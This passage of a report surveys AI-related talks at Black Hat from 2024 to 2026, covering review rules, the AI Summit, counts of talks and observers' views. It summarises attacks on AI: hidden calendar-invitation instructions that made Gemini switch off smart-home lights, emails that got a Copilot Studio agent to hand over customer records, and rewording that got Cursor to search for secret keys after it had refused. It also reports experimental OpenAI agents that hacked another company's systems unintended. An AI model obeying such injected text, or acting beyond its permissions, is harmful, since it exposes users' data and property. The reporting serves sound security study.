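Adam Shostack, the board member responsible for the Human Factors track, expanded its description for 2024 to include "interesting" uses of generative AI. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, the track now welcomes new ideas about generative AI "insofar as they manipulate or influence people". Like Hamiel, Shostack was trying to keep out the obvious, such as the fact that a fake voice can fool someone, which Black Hat's audience already knew by 2024. The description excludes simple ploys, and puts voice cloning and deepfake video in the same category as buying a delivery company's uniform to get into a building.

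Submitters had also begun using LLMs to write their proposals. The rules for the August 2024 conference prohibited proposals with text "generated entirely" by an LLM, and allowed LLMs only for editing or polishing the author's own writing. The word "entirely" left it somewhat unclear whether a paragraph half written by an LLM was allowed.

Black Hat stopped allowing any LLM-generated text for its European conference of December 2026. Researchers may still use an LLM for editing and to help review earlier work on the same subject, but the research, analysis and writing "must be yours". This may be difficult to enforce. In 2021, Lohn and Musser saw little hope of recognising GPT-3's posts by their style, and models have become far better writers since.

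The rest of the 2026 form has much in common with Hamiel's advice. Researchers must list three takeaways, and Black Hat asks them, "What can they do differently after your talk?" They must also explain what is new about their approach and, if their employer sells something related, how they will stay neutral. Black Hat doesn't credit Hamiel for any of this, and similar demands for originality go back to at least 2018.

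### The 2024 Briefings and the AI Track Meetup

In Kudelski Security's *Black Hat USA 2024 Activities and Preview* (2024), Hamiel called his selection of talks for the August conference "AI heavy" and said this was to be expected. He had long argued that generative AI was overhyped, but "overhyped doesn't mean useless". The abstracts in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* suggest that several speakers had the kind of practical experience he had asked for.

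Harang reported on the security of dozens of LLM applications at NVIDIA. In his team's experience, most of the risk that customers could not pass on to others lay in the application around the model, whereas most research looked at the model alone or at offensive output. Bill Demirkapi of Microsoft presented three uses of LLMs for handling reports of security flaws, such as predicting their severity, and promised that none was a "ChatGPT wrapper" or another chatbot.

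Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik of the cloud security company Wiz attacked services that run AI models for customers, including Hugging Face and Replicate. They uploaded malicious models, used them to break out into the underlying machines, and reached other customers' private models and data. Much of the work was classic hacking that a cloud security expert could follow without knowing how to fool a neural network. This may help explain how AI could take up more of the programme without driving out Black Hat's older skills.

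A year after Greshake's talk, prompt injection was well enough established to interest lawyers, and another Briefing covered whether it legally counts as hacking.

Hamiel also hosted the first AI Track Meetup that August, in space Black Hat had set aside for networking. Attendees could discuss AI problems with speakers and get advice on submitting a proposal. The Chatham House Rule applied, so people could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. This let newcomers admit what they didn't know, which was useful because, by Hamiel's account, many people in the field were still working out where they stood.

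### The AI Summit

Black Hat also added the AI Summit, a one-day event held on 6 August 2024, the day before the Briefings began. Tickets cost $949, or $1,049 in the last few days, according to Black Hat's guide for attendees, and the event sold out. Black Hat then added summits to its Canadian and European events that year.

Black Hat (2024) announced the summit as part of The AI Summit Series, which has run business conferences and exhibitions on AI since 2016 in cities such as London and New York. Informa owns both Black Hat and the series. A marketing director from Informa Tech's Applied Intelligence Group said on The AI Summit's London site that the new event would help leaders understand how best to use AI in their organisations.

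Both sponsors and attendees pay to take part in The AI Summit. The AI Summit (2024) named eleven sponsors for the first event, including Microsoft, Splunk and Trend Micro. A pass for the 2026 event cost $2,499. The AI Summit offered that year's sponsors the chance to "spotlight" their products to decision-makers and meet more than 500 senior executives. Sponsors could also show products in the AI Zone, part of the Business Hall.

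The summit chooses its content differently from the Briefings. Any researcher can propose a Briefing, and the Review Board judges it against published criteria. An Advisory Board of professionals drives the summit's agenda, according to The AI Summit's 2026 page. The summit has sponsors, but its talks are not necessarily advertisements, and Black Hat's 2026 programme counted the summits separately from both the peer-reviewed Briefings and the sponsored sessions. Summit talks do not go through the Briefings' review, so a count of AI talks at Black Hat that includes them combines talks selected in two different ways.

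The tone was different too. When Black Hat announced the summit, it called AI "an organization's newest and greatest weapon". Five months earlier, Hamiel had asked researchers to show that their LLMs worked at all. But some people take part in both, and The AI Summit listed Hamiel among its speakers for 2026.

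## 2025 and 2026: how much of the programme is about AI, and what observers said

Amanda Rousseau judged 35 of the 121 Briefings in August 2026, or 29%, "directly relevant" to the security of AI systems, to testing them by attacking them, or to using LLMs in attacks on other systems. Her count appeared in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026), which the AI security company Straiker published a week before the talks.

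This rule is broad enough to include a talk about breaking into a hardware wallet (a device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency) through a USB flaw, because the team had help from AI. Under Hamiel's 2023 rule that AI must be the main subject, the talk would probably have belonged in a hardware track. Straiker also sells AI security, so it had a reason to count generously.

Counting only talks with "AI" or "LLM" in the title still shows a large increase. Rousseau names 29 of the 35 talks, of which 14 have "AI" in the title and another 6 have "LLM". That makes at least 20 of 121, or 17%, compared with 3 of 117 in 2016 and 7 of about 90 in 2020 by similar counts.

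Nobody seems to have published consistent yearly counts for the years in between. Black Hat announced its 98 Briefings in 2023 without saying how many were about AI. Even the total for 2025 is uncertain. Semgrep, a company that sells a code scanner, counted 110 Briefings, while Brook (2025), in *10 Black Hat talks we want to see in 2025*, counted 118 sessions before the event.

### A rise of ten percentage points

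Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) compares talks from 2025 and 2026. It covers 2,295 talks at Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller conference held in Las Vegas the same week. Semgrep checked every talk against the same list of 27 topics, and a talk could have several. The share of talks with AI as a topic was ten percentage points higher in 2026.

The fixed list makes the direction of the change credible, but the figure mostly reflects DEF CON, which had 874 sessions in 2025, compared with 249 at Black Hat and BSidesLV combined. We also can't extend the series back a year, because tl;dr sec and Semgrep used different counting rules. tl;dr sec (2024) counted over 60 talks "related to AI" at the same three events in 2024, while Semgrep counted 105 with AI as a primary theme at DEF CON alone in 2025.

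Semgrep has its own interest in the subject. It sponsored all three events in 2026, and its chief technology officer spoke at Black Hat about combining an AI model with code scanning. The article also recommends pairing AI with a trustworthy checker, "such as Semgrep".

Semgrep also searched the talks for offensive and defensive vocabulary. AI talks that leaned toward offence rose from 23 to 47, while those that leaned toward defence fell from 19 to 17. This is a crude method, since a speaker who explains a defence usually has to describe the attack too. It also sorted only 42 AI talks from 2025, well under half of them. But the talks that Rousseau names for 2026 lean the same way:

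| Rousseau's category | Briefings named |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks on AI agents and assistants | 10 |
| LLMs used to find or exploit flaws | 9 |
| Defences and frameworks | 6 |
| Attacks on the infrastructure that runs AI | 2 |
| Policy and strategy | 2 |

Twelve of the 29 treat AI as the target of an attack. The nine in the second row treat it as a tool, though not always one for attackers. One of them is about using LLMs to find mistakes in ransomware so that victims can recover their files.

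### A calendar invitation and a web server

*Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 Briefing by Ben Nassi and colleagues, described an attack on Google's assistant Gemini. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its text, which Gemini read when it looked at the victim's calendar. Greshake and colleagues had used the same technique, indirect prompt injection, against Bing Chat two years earlier, but this attack had physical effects. Lohrmann (2025), in *What's Different About the Black Hat Conference, and What's New in 2025?*, quotes a headline from the trade publication Dark Reading that Gemini "Hijacks Smart Homes, Turns Off the Lights".

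The attackers didn't need a flaw in the lights or the network, because Gemini already had permission to operate the lights and the hidden text was enough to make it do so. Google had already released a mitigation, which Semgrep took as a sign of how serious the technique was. Dark Reading said the physical danger "could soon become reality", so the talk is evidence of what an attacker could do, not of attacks on real households.

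The 2026 Briefing *Can AI Do Novel Security Research? Meet the HTTP Terminator* was about using AI as a tool. In 2025, James Kettle of PortSwigger, a web security company, gave a talk called *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, based on years of research into how web servers handle requests. For 2026, Kettle built a system to do this kind of research by itself. According to Rousseau, the system invents new attack techniques and tries them on many live websites.

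The system found new ways to trigger a "desync". A large website usually passes each visitor's request through a chain of servers. In a desync, two of these servers put the end of a request in different places, so an attacker can get part of their own request treated as somebody else's. The system also found a new way to attack the intermediate servers that cloud companies run, and a group of attacks that exploit two programs reading the same data differently. These are all flaws in conventional software that a Black Hat audience would have recognised before ChatGPT, and AI was involved only in the search for them.

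Kettle's system earned bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, since companies have little reason to pay for false reports. It is weaker evidence that the AI did the inventing, because Kettle knew the subject very well and presumably built some of that knowledge into the system. Rousseau, writing before the talk, also didn't compare the system with Kettle working alone. Hamiel had found that kind of comparison missing from many proposals in 2023.

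In 2025, researchers using AI to find software flaws were already concerned with proving that the flaws were real. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt opened a Briefing by describing false positives as the "spectre" haunting offensive AI. He cited the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who was overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. Dolan-Gavitt ignored the model's claims and required it to produce an attack that visibly worked in a browser. By Semgrep's count, speakers mentioned false positives in 64 of 556 recorded talks from the three 2025 events. In 2026, a team from the Chinese company Tencent presented more than 100 flaws that its LLM system had found in Chrome and Android, which experts had already searched thoroughly.

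OpenAI's 2026 keynote, which Forrester (2026) called the week's most discussed session, described how the company's own experimental agents had hacked into another company's systems without anyone intending it. The keynote doesn't quite fit the category of AI as a "target" or AI as a "tool".

### "The '90s all over again"

Several speakers in 2025 thought AI products were repeating mistakes the industry had made a generation earlier. "It's the '90s all over again," said Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. SC Media attended three AI Briefings and an off-site panel organised by the password company 1Password, and built its report, *Black Hat* (2025), around this complaint.

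Part of the complaint is an analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection, which Rebecca Lynch of NVIDIA drew in a talk with Harang. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. An LLM offers no such separation, so in this respect AI products are worse off than the websites of the 1990s. Harang therefore advised designers to assume that an attacker can take over the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

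Bargury's colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat demonstrated an attack on an agent without such limits. Zenity had used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one at the consulting firm McKinsey. Sharbat sent it a series of emails, and it replied with customer records, without anyone on the receiving end having to click anything. Microsoft blocked those messages and paid Zenity a bounty, but Bargury expected different wording to get through. Another Zenity researcher, Marina Simakov, had found that rewording worked on the coding tool Cursor, which refused to search for secret keys but agreed once the request used another name for them.

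The other part of the complaint is that AI products contain the same flaws as older software. Hamiel and Nils Amiet, his colleague at Kudelski Security, had looked for flaws in AI tools that help programmers write and check code. They found a way to steal secrets, including private encryption keys, from one of these tools, CodeRabbit, and the company has since fixed the flaw. In The AI Summit's *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), an interview from two weeks before the talk, Hamiel said that almost none of their attacks used prompt injection and that "all these old vulnerabilities are back with a vengeance."

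The literal complaint has stronger evidence behind it, since the researchers broke into real products and the makers had to repair them. These cases don't show how common such flaws are, because SC Media chose the three talks it thought most promising, and researchers at companies that sell security have good reasons to present their successes.

Hamiel's explanation was that "most of AI security is just application and product security", because a model does nothing until somebody builds it into an application, which is where most of the risks arise. Harang had reached much the same view in 2024 after examining NVIDIA's own applications. If they are right, the growth in AI talks reflects a smaller change in skills than the titles suggest, as the 2024 Wiz talk had hinted.

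Hamiel also said that for most of his career AI had been a defender's tool, used to detect malware or spot oddities in logs. In the year before the interview, researchers had begun experimenting with it to find vulnerabilities. He thought the bigger change was in the weaknesses that companies take on when they adopt AI, since they were not used to systems that "can be talked into" doing things their developers never intended. Asked which skill to learn, he favoured offensive security, and admitted that he was biased because it was his own field. The interview was publicity for the AI Summit, whose Advisory Board he sat on, but he also complained about hype.

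### Conversations, booths and Briefings

Geller's *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference* (2026) says a visitor in 2026 would have been "hard-pressed to overhear a conversation that wasn't about AI". Geller writes for Cybersecurity Dive, which belongs to Informa TechTarget, part of the same group as Black Hat, but outlets outside the group had the same impression. SC Magazine UK's *AI agents and cybersecurity threats dominate discussions at Black Hat* cites The Register for the view that nearly every conversation at Black Hat and DEF CON centred on AI. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), from the antivirus company ESET, put AI at "center stage". Lohrmann, who spoke at the 2025 event, wrote that year that AI "dominated all conversations".

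The observers' agreement about what people were discussing is convincing, but even by Rousseau's broad rule, 86 of the 121 Briefings in 2026 were not about AI. HD Moore, for instance, spoke about flaws in the small controllers that let staff manage a server remotely. In *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year*, Kymberlee Price, who has been on the Review Board since 2016, picked out three themes from the 2026 Briefings: security culture, trust in supply chains, and the autonomy that people give to AI systems. In its own announcement, Black Hat put "AI & Autonomous Threats" first among four key themes, ahead of cyber conflict, systems under stress, and identity and trust.

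Forrester's analysts (2025) wrote that even "a cursory glance at the briefings agenda" would confirm that offensive security was still Black Hat's "heart and soul", while messages about AI agents dominated "virtually every vendor booth" in the Business Hall, the conference's exhibition floor. At least half a dozen booths advertised the "first AI-powered SOC" (a security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks), but the analysts found that the agents on show automated single tasks rather than whole jobs. More than one vendor boasted of an agent that summarised alerts from the vendor's own product. When the analysts asked why the vendor didn't just improve the alerts, they got circular answers.

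Forrester gave no count to support its judgment about the Briefings, but Semgrep found that Black Hat's talks leaned toward offence in both 2025 and 2026. More AI doesn't have to mean less offence, since the growth in AI talks was in offensive ones. The title of Futurum Group's *Black Hat 2025, Def Con, And Others* (2025) continues "Yes, AI, Sure, But Much, Much More", which describes the 2025 Briefings better than reports that AI dominated completely.

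### Did AI crowd out other subjects?

A year later Forrester was less reassuring, writing that AI and newly funded marketing budgets had "crowded out familiar, practical risks" and that critical infrastructure, industrial systems, connected devices, browsers and mobile phones all got far less attention. The passage is about the Business Hall, where exhibitors pay for space, so it may well be accurate about the booths but not the talks.

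Semgrep's data on talks support only part of Forrester's claim. Talks on connected devices and hardware declined at all three events in 2026, as did those on data privacy. But talks on identity and on endpoint platforms, meaning the computers and other devices people work on, increased at Black Hat. If Semgrep's endpoint category includes phones and browsers, the increase in endpoint talks counts against Forrester's claim. Semgrep's article doesn't give separate results for industrial systems, phones or browsers.

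Forrester reported in its 2025 review that connected devices and industrial systems had received more attention that year, including a small summit of their own, even though AI was already all over the Business Hall. Mobile security was "conspicuous by its absence" from both the booths and the Briefings, which the AI boom of 2026 can't have caused.

The AI talks also covered some of the supposedly missing subjects. The flaws Tencent presented were in a browser and a mobile operating system. Another 2026 Briefing used LLMs to find vulnerabilities in the software of connected devices, and a third was about the security of browsers with built-in AI assistants. Semgrep concluded that AI was mostly joining other subjects rather than replacing them, because a talk can be about both a type of vulnerability and the use of an LLM. That seems right for browsers and phones, but less convincing for the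 subjects that declined even though Semgrep let each talk count under several topics.

Forrester also wrote that deepfakes and social engineering hardly came up in the 2026 keynotes and Briefings. Heiding, whose phishing experiment was a favourite of Forrester's analysts in 2023, returned in August 2026 with a Briefing partly about social engineering with AI.

Forrester had its own ties to Black Hat. Two of its analysts, Jeff Pollard and Heidi Shey, gave a 2026 Briefing on detecting what AI agents intend to do. In its review, Forrester describes the talk at length and promises clients more research on the subject. A third analyst, Jess Burn, was on the programme of the 2025 AI Summit alongside Hamiel, according to TechIntelPro (2025). These ties would normally encourage praise for AI content, which makes the complaint about crowding out somewhat more credible.

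### The Review Board's closing panel

At the start of the 2025 conference, Jeff Moss told the audience, "We don't fully know what AI will disrupt yet" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Black Hat ends with the Locknote, a panel of Review Board members, which was open to almost all pass holders that year, according to Thinkst's *Locknote* (2025). The 2025 panel was fairly optimistic.

Moss and Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, agreed that AI would help defenders act faster, for example by shutting down a compromised account or sending suspicious code for review. IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025) quotes Adkins as adding, "It'll take a while for us to trust that." Jason Haddix, who runs the security company Arcanum, told the crowd that the scale AI brings would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders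 have always had too few people to protect all their code.

Daniel Cuthbert, head of cybersecurity research at the bank Santander, then jokingly asked who was worried about losing their job to "our robotic overlords", and counted four raised hands. The count is weak evidence of what the audience believed, because the question was a joke and people may not want colleagues or employers to see them worry. One attendee told IT Brew of concerns that AI would replace human security analysts. That year, Forrester's analysts noticed that vendors had stopped using the conference to recruit.

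IT Brew pointed out that some of the optimists worked for companies designing AI defences. It also quoted Ian Paterson, chief executive of the security company Plurilock, who thought attackers had the advantage because they "don't have a compliance department slowing them down".

In a 2026 keynote, David Weston argued that AI was making flaws so easy to find and exploit that defenders could no longer rely on patching faster. He said they should build software with fewer flaws to begin with, partly by using programming languages that prevent common memory errors. In a keynote the next day, Yan Shoshitaishvili described rewriting important software libraries in one such language, Rust, and finding that the bugs did not disappear.

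AI can also write the patches, but research 1Password presented at the event suggests people still need to check them. According to Forrester, only 26% of the LLM-generated patches fully fixed the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. More than half left a way to attack the program, introduced a new vulnerability, or both. Another 20% stopped the attack but changed the program's behaviour. Forrester doesn't say which models wrote the patches or how many 1Password tested, so the percentages may not hold for the best current models. A hurried defender could easily miss the failures, because the patches routinely looked complete.
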